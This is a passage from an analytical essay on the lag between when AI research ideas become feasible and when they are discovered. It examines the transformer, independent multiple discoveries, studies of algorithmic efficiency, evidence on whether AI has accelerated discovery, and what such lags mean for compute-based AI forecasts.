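A lack of data doesn't explain the five years. The English-German collection had 4.5 million sentence pairs, and by 2005 Google had gathered enough text for a successful translation system. More than half of the 850 million words in the English-French collection that Bahdanau and colleagues used came from the European Parliament and the United Nations, which had been producing translations for decades. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a small transformer on 40,000 examples from a collection published in 1993 to work out the grammatical structure of sentences. It scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.4 for a leading program of 2006.

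Software would have slowed a team building a transformer in 2012 but probably not stopped it. Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which GPU programs already did well. The team would have had to write more of its own code than Google's researchers did, but Krizhevsky had done that for AlexNet.

Missing ideas better explain when the transformer arrived, because Vaswani and colleagues combined several recent ideas. The table shows how long the transformer took to arrive after each possible last prerequisite.

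| Possible last prerequisite | Date | Time until the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast enough graphics cards | 2010–2012 | 5–7 years |
| Attention | September 2014 | 2 years 9 months |
| Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer | December 2015 | 1 year 6 months |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size | July 2016 | 11 months |

The shorter lags are right only if the transformer could not have worked without the later ideas. Vaswani and colleagues tested some of its parts by changing them one at a time. Removing dropout lowered the BLEU score by 1.2 points, using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered it by 0.9, and removing label smoothing, another training technique, lowered it by 0.5. They report no version without residual connections or layer normalisation. A six-layer network would probably have trained badly without them, but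 a shallower one might have trained well enough. Their two-layer version, which had both, scored only 2.1 points less than the full model.

A lag of one to three years after the last missing idea therefore seems reasonable. This short lag counts from 2014 at the earliest, because nobody had published attention for translation before then. Attention came about two years after the graphics cards, and the transformer took nearly three more. Someone who dated ripeness by compute alone would add the two lags and get about five years.

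### Fast weights and convolutions

Some designs related to the transformer are much older. In March 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which one keeps rewriting the other's weights, which he called fast weights. He and two colleagues later argued that this amounts to a simplified transformer (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021)).

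The mathematics is short. Without the softmax and the scaling, the result of attention for a query q is

Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q = Wq,

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of word j. The sum in brackets is a matrix of weights, W. Each new word adds its own v kᵀ to this matrix, so the network can keep updating W instead of storing every key and comparing the query with all of them. Updating a matrix in this way is what a fast-weight network does.

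Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the algebra is correct. It applies only to the simplified version. A matrix has a fixed size, so it can keep only a limited number of associations apart, at most 64 if each key has 64 numbers. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes this memory problem and a different way of updating the weights meant to reduce it. The 2017 transformer avoids the problem by keeping all the keys, but this requires more computation for long texts.

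A researcher in 1991 could not have trained the base transformer, because a workstation doing ten million operations a second would have needed about 10,000 years. If fast weights count as the same idea, the idea came some twenty years before the compute to use it on this scale. That compute was available by 2012, but the idea still didn't produce a transformer then. Vaswani and colleagues do not cite the 1991 report, so they may have reached their design without it. As with Mendel's laws, publishing the idea early did not ensure that people would use it once they could.

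The rivals closest in time to the transformer used convolutions. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and Grangier, November 2016) kept a recurrent decoder but replaced the recurrent encoder with convolutional layers, which can process all the words at once. This more than doubled the speed of translation on ordinary processors. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring and Auli, May 2017), which appeared a month before the transformer, introduced a fully convolutional system. That system translated more accurately than Google's recurrent system and about ten times as fast.

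A convolutional layer connects only nearby words, so information about distant ones must pass through several layers. The transformer connects every pair of words directly. It beat the convolutional system by about two BLEU points on English-to-German translation with a third of the computation.

The inventors of these systems solved the same problem in different ways, so the systems are not quite a multiple. They are good evidence that by 2016 several teams knew recurrence was holding them back, and that at least one team would soon have found a way around it without self-attention. But we don't know how well convolutional networks would have worked as the basis for much larger language models, because most of the effort went into transformers.

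### Thirty-six later innovations

The transformer could be unusual, so a larger sample of ideas is useful. Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including innovations inherited from earlier versions of the models. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could do.

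Among innovations whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the researchers must have spent more as well as used better chips. If these trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to develop.

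These figures measure how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett notes this and adds that people would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner if compute were scarce. On the other hand, he could not count failed experiments that researchers left out of their papers.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. About half needed no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Researchers could also have developed about half on hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

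His table gives some reasons to be careful with the two halves. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Of the other 27, only ten or so fit under the GPT-2 limit. Some of the nine still needed many chips because they were methods for dividing work among chips, and one used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

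Barnett's hardware estimate also covers only the 23 innovations whose hardware capacity he could find. Most of the missing ones took more than 10^22 FLOP, which suggests large clusters, so the share that eight H100s could have produced is probably lower than his figure.

The table is also useful for estimating lags, although Barnett did not use it that way. Several of the innovations that needed less compute came years after the ideas they modify.

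| Innovation | Idea it modifies | Published | Gap | FLOP in the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a different function inside the transformer's layers | Transformer, June 2017 | February 2020 | 2 years 8 months | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation | Layer normalisation, July 2016 | October 2019 | 3 years 3 months | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Rotary embeddings, a better way to mark the position of words | Transformer, June 2017 | February 2021 | 3 years 8 months | 9.6 × 10^19 |
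| A way to calculate attention with much less memory | Transformer, June 2017 | December 2021 | 4 years 6 months | 2.0 × 10^18 |

Compute can't explain these gaps. Some translation systems of 2017 had taken more than 10^21 FLOP to train, and the experiments on the last innovation used less compute than training the base transformer. As with the mathematical proofs, though, the gaps are only upper limits on the lag. Demand probably also grew, since few people needed to save memory on attention until they wanted models to read long texts. Even so, gaps of three or four years were common in a fast-growing field where researchers knew exactly which design they wanted to improve.

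### Which ideas contributed most

A delay of four years matters little if the idea improves a model only slightly. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each idea contributed. By an earlier estimate, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so developers could reach the same performance with about 1/22,000 of the compute.

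Gundlach and colleagues express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one, the gain is 10. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the activation function or the way of marking positions. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. The individual gains from all the changes between an older recurrent network and a modern transformer multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from making the changes together was only 7.9.

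They then tested whether the gains grew with compute by comparing the transformer with an older network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which was the standard recurrent design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77 times.

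This makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. Suppose the part of a network's error that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−α) for LSTMs and C^(−β) for transformers, where C is compute. If β is larger than α, the gain from switching grows as

C^(1 − α/β).

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. That implies the advantage is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.35, so ten times as much compute slightly more than doubles it.

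The other scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The table shows what each change contributes at 2023 levels of compute. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculate the shares from the logarithms of the gains.

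| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the tested changes whose gains don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain. MIT FutureTech, which produced the study, gave a figure of 91 per cent in a summary of an earlier version, which extended the trend to 2025 compute levels.

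The large numbers depend on extrapolating a trend from about 10^16 FLOP to more than 10^22, and the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection or any methods from after 2023, and their estimate is lower than the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

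Only a large error would overturn the main finding, though, because no other change they tested had an effect close to the transformer's. One idea seems to have contributed more than all the small ones combined. That weakens the case for treating algorithmic progress as smooth, as compute-based forecasts usually do. It also means that the three- or four-year wait for rotary embeddings probably slowed the field much less than an equal delay to the transformer would have.

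### Do the largest advances need the largest computers?

If the best ideas show their full value only with a lot of compute, researchers may not be able to recognise them without it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish compute-independent algorithmic advances, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm at a small scale but become valuable with more compute.

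They estimated gains mostly from published results. They put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 and that of mixture-of-experts, a design in which each word activates only a few of many specialised sub-networks, at 7 to 11. They classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated a gain of about 1.7 each for rotary embeddings and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights to test sparse attention and multi-query attention, two advances from the compute-dependent group. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the earlier words. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values among the parallel attention calculations.

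| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The first two methods wasted compute in the smaller model and neither saved nor wasted much in the larger one. This fits the theory, but two sizes that differ by a factor of about two are weak evidence of a trend. The gains from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings were smaller in the larger model, although they are supposed to be independent of compute. The results for sparse attention are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower error than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

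Multi-query attention is a poor test in any case, because its purpose is to make a finished model run faster, not to make training more efficient. It did this at a small scale in the 2019 paper that introduced it, cutting the decoder's time per word from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Engineers could also have predicted from its memory savings that it would help more in larger models.

The view that large advances need a lot of compute faces a more general objection. Researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention with very little compute, on the order of 10^19 FLOP for the main experiments. One H100 at full speed could do that in about three hours, and a large training run of 2025 took roughly ten million times as much. These three were chosen because they were large advances, and a large advance may be unusually easy to notice in a small experiment. But people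 use the same examples to argue that the largest advances depend on compute.

Sanderson and colleagues accept part of this. They say that they classify advances by the scale at which the main benefits appear, and that researchers may often first identify a compute-dependent advance in smaller experiments. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an idea can be found in small experiments and still show most of its value only at a large scale.

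In 2017, the transformer's inventors needed half a day on eight GPUs to show that it was the best translation system available. Training GPT-3, which showed three years later how much a transformer could learn from ordinary text, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 95,000 times as much compute. A forecaster in 2017 could have known about the transformer without knowing how much it would matter.

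Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that an even smaller test could have revealed the transformer's advantage. They found the 7.9-fold advantage over LSTMs at a level of performance that a modern transformer reaches with only 10^15 FLOP. One of the 2010 gaming cards could have trained that transformer in about 40 minutes and the matching LSTM in about five hours. However, a network at that level predicts text very badly, with as much uncertainty about the next piece of a word as a random choice among 200 possibilities. A researcher in 2010 would have had to care about a comparison between two poor models and believe that the difference would last as they improved.

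Researchers can now make that judgement better by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and estimating how a large model will perform. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities this way, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. If an advantage grows steadily with compute, a team can detect the growth without training the largest model.

The method depends on the quality of the small experiments behind it. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation about model size and data also came from fitted curves, and it was wrong. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the mistake to small models, an incomplete count of the weights and a poorly chosen training schedule. Only the first would have required more compute to fix. Developers may have followed the wrong rule for about two years, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced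 compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some ideas look worse than existing methods in every test researchers can afford to run. Such ideas would be the hardest to find. If they exist, more compute would make them ripe, much as the third step of the argument for short delays assumes, and only the few laboratories with the largest computers could find them. The transformer was not such an idea. Many laboratories could have afforded to test it in 2012, so its five-year wait must be due mainly to what researchers had not yet thought of.

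## AI laboratories that reached the same idea at nearly the same time

The transformer's closest rivals solved the same problem in different ways. In several other cases, AI teams described almost the same method within weeks or months of each other. These cases look like good evidence that AI ideas come promptly, but we also need to know when each idea became ripe.

### Random choices that a network can learn from

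Some neural networks pick one option at random, such as which part of an image to examine. This blocks backpropagation, as do neurons that output only 0 or 1.

A method published in 1954 makes such a choice by adding random noise. If option i has probability π_i, we draw a number g_i from a certain distribution, add it to log π_i, and pick the option with the largest total. In November 2016 two teams replaced "pick the largest" with softmax:

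y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

Lowering the temperature, τ, brings the result closer to a definite choice. With totals of 2, 1 and 0, the largest weight is 67 per cent when τ is 1 and over 99.9 per cent when τ is 0.1. As with attention, the weights change gradually, so backpropagation works. Eric Jang wrote the whole method in one line of a blog post, *Tutorial* (2016).

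Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, say that another team found the same method independently. That team's paper, *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), calls the two efforts concurrent. However, Shixiang Gu, of Jang's team, and Andriy Mnih, of the other, had already coauthored a paper on training networks that make discrete choices. Both teams also tested the method by having a network predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. But they handled the training objective differently, which suggests that neither copied the other.

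The last prerequisite was probably the reparameterisation trick, which rewrites a random number as a fixed formula applied to noise, such as μ + σε. According to *The Concrete Distribution*, three teams found the trick independently. It appeared in December 2013, so the lag was just under three years. Compute doesn't explain the timing, because the test images were only 28 pixels wide and the networks were small.

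The lag could be much longer. In 1997 Brendan Frey passed random noise through an S-shaped function to get outputs close to 0 or 1, which is nearly the same idea for two options. If a competent researcher could have extended this to many options, the lag was about nineteen years. However, few people would have had a use for the result before 2013.

### Moving noise towards pictures

A flow model that generates images starts with random noise and moves it step by step until it becomes a picture. A network supplies the velocity at each place and time. Researchers introduced the continuous version in 2018, but training it was slow because they had to simulate the whole path repeatedly.

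Three papers in September and October 2022 removed the simulation. In the simplest version, we take some noise x₀ and a picture x₁, choose a point on the straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and train the network to predict the direction of the line. The quantity to minimise is the average of

‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Suppose each picture is a single number. One line runs from noise at 2 to a picture at 10, and another from noise at 5 to a picture at 1. A quarter of the way along, both pass through 4, but the first line rises by 8 over its full length and the second falls by 4. The network can output only one value for that place and time, so it learns the average, which is 2 if the lines are equally common. Following these averages still takes the noise as a whole to the right mixture of pictures, although individual points no longer follow the original lines.

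Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, called their version rectified flow and focused on making the paths straight, so that a generator could follow them in very few steps. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, allowed almost any path between the two ends and mainly used a curved one. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, treated the paths of diffusion models, then the leading image generators, as a special case. *Wavefunction Flows* (2025) adds a fourth method, action matching, and describes all four as developed independently from different perspectives.

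The teams worked in Texas, in New York, and at Meta and the Weizmann Institute, but they built on the same earlier work. According to *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), diffusion models were the first of this family that researchers could train without simulation. In November 2020, Yang Song and colleagues showed that every diffusion model has a matching flow. The teams' idea came a year and ten months after that result and about four years after the continuous flows of 2018. Counting from 2018 is plausible because the averaging technique that inspired Lipman and colleagues had been in print since 2011.

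During those years, researchers were looking for a way to avoid simulation. One attempt in 2021 required sums that are hard to estimate for large images, and another in 2022 gave biased results. Lipman and colleagues say their first theorem follows from one that Stefano Peluchetti proved in 2021. A shortage of compute was not holding researchers back, since on one set of photographs Lipman and colleagues' method trained on a third fewer images than a 2021 diffusion model, with a network only 25 per cent larger.

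### Guessing several words ahead

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full run of the model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single run.

The checking rule preserves the large model's probabilities exactly. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large one gives it p, the program accepts the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too low a probability. Suppose the small model gives A and B 50 per cent each, and the large model gives them 70 and 30. The program accepts every A and 60 per cent of the Bs, and replaces the rejected Bs with As. A then comes up 50 + 20 = 70 per cent of the time, matching the large model.

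Leviathan, Kalman and Matias used speculative decoding to make an existing Google model two to three times faster without retraining it, and published the method in November 2022 in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Early in 2023, Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, published the same idea under the name speculative sampling.

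Neither team was the first to use a small model to draft for a large one. *Speculative Decoding* (March 2022) already had a drafting model and a checking step. It claims to be the first work to build explicitly on speculative execution, an old technique in which computer processors start on instructions they may not need. The new contribution in November was a rule that leaves the output unchanged and works with ordinary models.

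The transformer, which can check many tokens at once, was available from June 2017. In October 2019, Google published the family of large and small models that Leviathan and colleagues used. The lag is three to five and a half years. Better hardware may account for some of it, since *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) finds that most of these methods give a larger speed-up on more powerful GPUs. Demand probably accounts for more, because making a model write faster is worth much more when millions of people use it. ChatGPT came out in the same month as Leviathan and colleagues' paper.

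### Reasoning by trial and error

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies released models of the same kind, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5.

All three used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy. DeepSeek's version has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i a score of

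A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where the reward r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely. DeepSeek reported that this alone raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

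The method works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of any reward is 1.6 per cent. At a success rate of 10 per cent, it is 81 per cent. A stronger starting model therefore helps a great deal, and it takes more compute to train. Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that compute makes ideas ripe.

The other ingredients were older. A basic form of reinforcement learning for neural networks dates from 1992, and in January 2022 Google researchers showed that large language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was surely strong enough to start from. The lag between having all the ingredients and the announcement of o1 is therefore between one and a half and nearly three years. OpenAI must have found the method before announcing it, so the true lag is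 somewhat shorter.

### Telling a multiple from an imitation

An announcement can help rivals even if it leaves out the method. OpenAI kept o1's training procedure secret but disclosed that it used reinforcement learning and that the model's results improved with more training and more time to think. Rivals then knew that the approach worked and was worth a large budget. The MIT inventors of RSA got similar help from reading that public-key cryptography was possible.

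DeepSeek published the scoring method above in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and had used it to train a model on mathematics. It still had to work out much of the training method, and it reported that two more complicated approaches, searching a tree of possible steps and rewarding each step separately, had not worked well. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after o1, and we can't tell how long it would have taken if OpenAI had said nothing.

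R1 and Kimi k1.5 are an even weaker example of simultaneous invention. They came out on the same day, but both teams had seen the same announcement four months earlier, so the timing mostly reflects how long a capable laboratory needed to respond.

One way to identify true multiples is to compare the gap between publications with the time the work takes. If a project needs several months of experiments and writing, a team that publishes a few weeks after its rival must have started before it heard of the rival's result. The 2016 papers and the 2022 flow papers pass this test. Speculative decoding is less certain, because the sampling rule is short and two or three months might be enough to copy it. Reasoning models fail the test, so partial imitation is the most likely explanation.

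| Idea | Gap between rivals | Likely date of ripeness | Lag | Could the later team have imitated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax and Concrete distributions | Under a month | December 2013, possibly 1997 | 3 years, possibly 19 | Very unlikely |
| Flow matching, rectified flow and stochastic interpolants | About a month | 2018 to November 2020 | 2 to 4 years | Very unlikely |
| Speculative decoding | 2 to 3 months | June 2017 to October 2019 | 3 to 5½ years | Possibly |
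| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 4 months | January 2022 to March 2023 | 1½ to 2¾ years | Partly |

The dates of ripeness are judgements, and someone who considers a later paper essential would get a shorter lag. Even so, every lag in the table is several times longer than the gap beside it. These ideas took years to arrive after becoming possible, even though the field was growing fast and had plenty of money. Estimating the lag from the gap would wrongly suggest that they took only months.

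Chance could account for some of the short gaps. If an idea takes three years to find on average, there is about a 3 per cent chance that a second team finds it within a month of the first. AI researchers publish thousands of new methods a year, so we should expect some near-ties even among ideas that are slow to arrive. The chance that two more teams find the same idea within that month is much lower, about 1 in 2,600. The flow papers therefore probably had a common cause, such as the success of diffusion models, which drew many mathematically trained people to the same problem at once.

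These four ideas are well known partly because several teams reached them, so the table has the same bias as the older lists of multiples.

### Two proofs from one model

In 2026, two efforts to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography ended about three hours apart, and both relied on the same AI system, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

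The problem concerns unclonable encryption, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that a thief can't turn the ciphertext into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern form of the problem in 2019. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions.

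Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried the problem a couple of years before and failed. He and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, later heard it posed in a talk at Berkeley. Ragavan gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newly released OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default. He let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used the same model inside software built at Sahai's university to help models propose and criticise solutions. They submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m., and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. He said the idea had formed about two weeks earlier.

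Both papers credit the model with the main ideas. Neither has been peer reviewed, although Broadbent and another specialist told Scientific American that the results looked convincing. Shortly before posting, Ananth realised that he had seen the model's first construction somewhere. Broadbent and others had published essentially the same one earlier in the year, so the new part was the proof that it offered the stronger security.

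Neither team copied the other, but they were hardly independent. They took the question from the same talk and put it to the same model. A small calculation shows why this matters. If each team has a chance p of solving a problem, and c measures how closely their chances of success are linked, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then the probability that both solve it is

p² + c p(1 − p).

When p is 10 per cent, both teams succeed 1 per cent of the time if their results are independent, 5.5 per cent if c is one half, and 10 per cent if they always succeed or fail together. Sharing a model can therefore make multiples up to ten times as common in this example without making either team more likely to succeed. If the teams always succeed or fail together, the second proof adds no information, because the first team's success already guarantees the second's.

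Shared models should make simultaneous discoveries more common and make them weaker evidence that an idea was easy to find. They also make imitation harder to rule out, because a team that can go from a question to a paper in two weeks could have heard another team's answer first and still published within a month of it.

The story still supports short delays in one respect, because whatever the problem had needed before, it was solved within weeks of two teams having both the question and the model. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into, given how many schemes and conjectures were already in print. But the model, like the mathematicians Herbert Simon questioned over lunch, was given a problem that someone had already stated clearly.

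Wide reliance on a few models could even lengthen some delays. If a thousand researchers put their questions to the same system and it has a blind spot, they may all miss the same idea. The effective number of searchers, n in the average wait 1/(np), would then be far below a thousand.

### Whether discovery has sped up

If AI systems now help to find ideas, future lags may be shorter than those measured in the past. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked for a change in the pace of public discoveries in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*. It compared 2026 with earlier years in software security, mathematics and algorithmic efficiency.

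| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Visible role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported in cURL, a program that transfers data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June | 15 of the 36 |
| Flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | 18 confirmed |
| Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August | 37 of the 342 |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Not known |
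| Fastest training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images | 2.59 seconds | About 2 seconds | An AI system set the record |

The rise in software flaws is the clearest. The number of more serious flaws rose less, as did the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, although exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

Mathematics probably sped up too, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. METR also counted solutions to problems on existing lists. AI helped solve three of these in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century. METR considers this weak evidence because such solutions are rare.

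METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress in algorithms, the area that matters most for an AI forecast. The records include chess software, file compression, the theory of matrix multiplication and the nanoGPT contest, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI systems have made five credited contributions to the contest, and these account for a fairly small part of the total gain.

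Only a large change would stand out in the nanoGPT record, where progress has been uneven. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. It improved little from January to August 2025, then steadily from September. METR notes that people may have used AI in the improvements since September without crediting it.

The public record may also omit what AI companies discover internally. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one part of the training of its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had run the training of a "speculator", the small model that guesses upcoming tokens in speculative decoding, and that the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Companies have good reason to keep larger gains secret. Anthropic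 has also limited how far its Fable 5 model will help outsiders develop advanced language models, so the same systems may do more inside a laboratory than public contests show.

METR suggests that discovery may have sped up more in security because people have spent far more on it there, because the task suits language models better, or because the data are better. If spending is the reason, a company could speed up its search for better AI algorithms by spending more on it. If the reason is that a program can quickly check whether a software flaw is real, the speedup may not carry over to AI ideas that look no better than existing methods until someone tests them at great expense.

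## What a lag would add to a compute-based forecast

If an AI idea arrives ten years after it becomes ripe, a compute-based forecast may be less than ten years too early. Some of the delay may pass while computers are still too small for the finished system, and the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress may already account for some of it.

### Where ideas enter the models

Cotra's biological anchors forecast counts much of the search for ideas as compute. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she says that older forecasts expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. She thinks they underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program to run on it. Her own estimate includes the compute needed to find that program through training.

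Researchers still have to design the training run. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives the most weight to the possibility that they could scale up the largest neural networks of the day. The compute required is then

F × H × KP^α.

F is the compute the model uses in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would in a second. H is the number of subjective seconds in one trial, which is how long it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. KP^α is the number of trials that training takes, which grows with the number of weights, P.

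Cotra thought H could be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A new idea could greatly reduce H. If someone found a way to teach a year-long task with useful feedback every hour, H would fall by a factor of about 8,800, and so would the compute required.

Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's model in a report for Open Philanthropy, the funder where she also worked. In a footnote, he defines an amount of compute as enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020 if experts from that year could do it given roughly two to five years to experiment with the compute and design the training run. But Cotra's forecast gives the date when the compute becomes affordable, without adding those years.

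A compute-based forecast can reasonably leave out lags if researchers can do the work beforehand on smaller machines. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, that the physical compute available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Researchers could therefore afford a run about a thirteenth of the size two years before the final run becomes affordable, and about a six-hundredth of the size five years before. These smaller runs are useful practice for most ideas, but perhaps not for a scale-dependent innovation that looks useless in small experiments.

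Cotra also considered "breakthrough" progress, which would make an impossibly difficult training problem feasible, but she did not treat the lack of a breakthrough as a cause of delay. In a passage quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she argues that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. If so, new ideas can only make the date earlier.

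This reasoning depends on the expensive route working. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra assigned a 10 per cent probability to all her anchors being far too low. She also expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data, testing and regulation could delay AI even when compute was affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates decades away, because someone would probably have found a different path by then.

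Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up GPT would work at all, and suspected that a larger GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Language models have since improved much more than that, which is evidence against his view. But developers also added new methods, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, so we don't know how much the 2020 design would have improved from scaling alone.

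Matthew Barnett's 2023 framework for Epoch AI treats ideas similarly. He estimated that transformative AI would require about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A forecaster who expects missing ideas to delay transformative AI can raise that requirement or lower the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

### How a forecaster can count ideas twice

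An estimate of algorithmic progress already allows for the time ideas usually take to arrive, because researchers measure progress over years in which some ideas came promptly and others late. If the late ones had come sooner, the measured rate would have been higher.

Suppose AI needs a million times as much effective compute as it has today. The Epoch AI figures in Astral Codex Ten include a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which brings the growth of effective compute to about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the wait is 5.8 years. If algorithms stopped improving, it would be 10.8 years. A forecaster who adds five years to the 5.8 because useful ideas come slowly gets the same result as one who assumes no useful ideas will arrive.

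A smooth trend can be misleading if rare ideas produce most of it, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models. Suppose that small improvements raise efficiency 1.4-fold a year and that one idea worth a hundredfold gain arrives every six years. Together they average about threefold a year. A millionfold increase then takes 5.7 years if the next big idea comes in time, or 8.5 years if it never comes and only extra compute and small improvements contribute. The delay is less than three years because more compute can substitute for the missing idea.

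In general, the most that a missing efficiency idea can cost is

log(G) / log(g),

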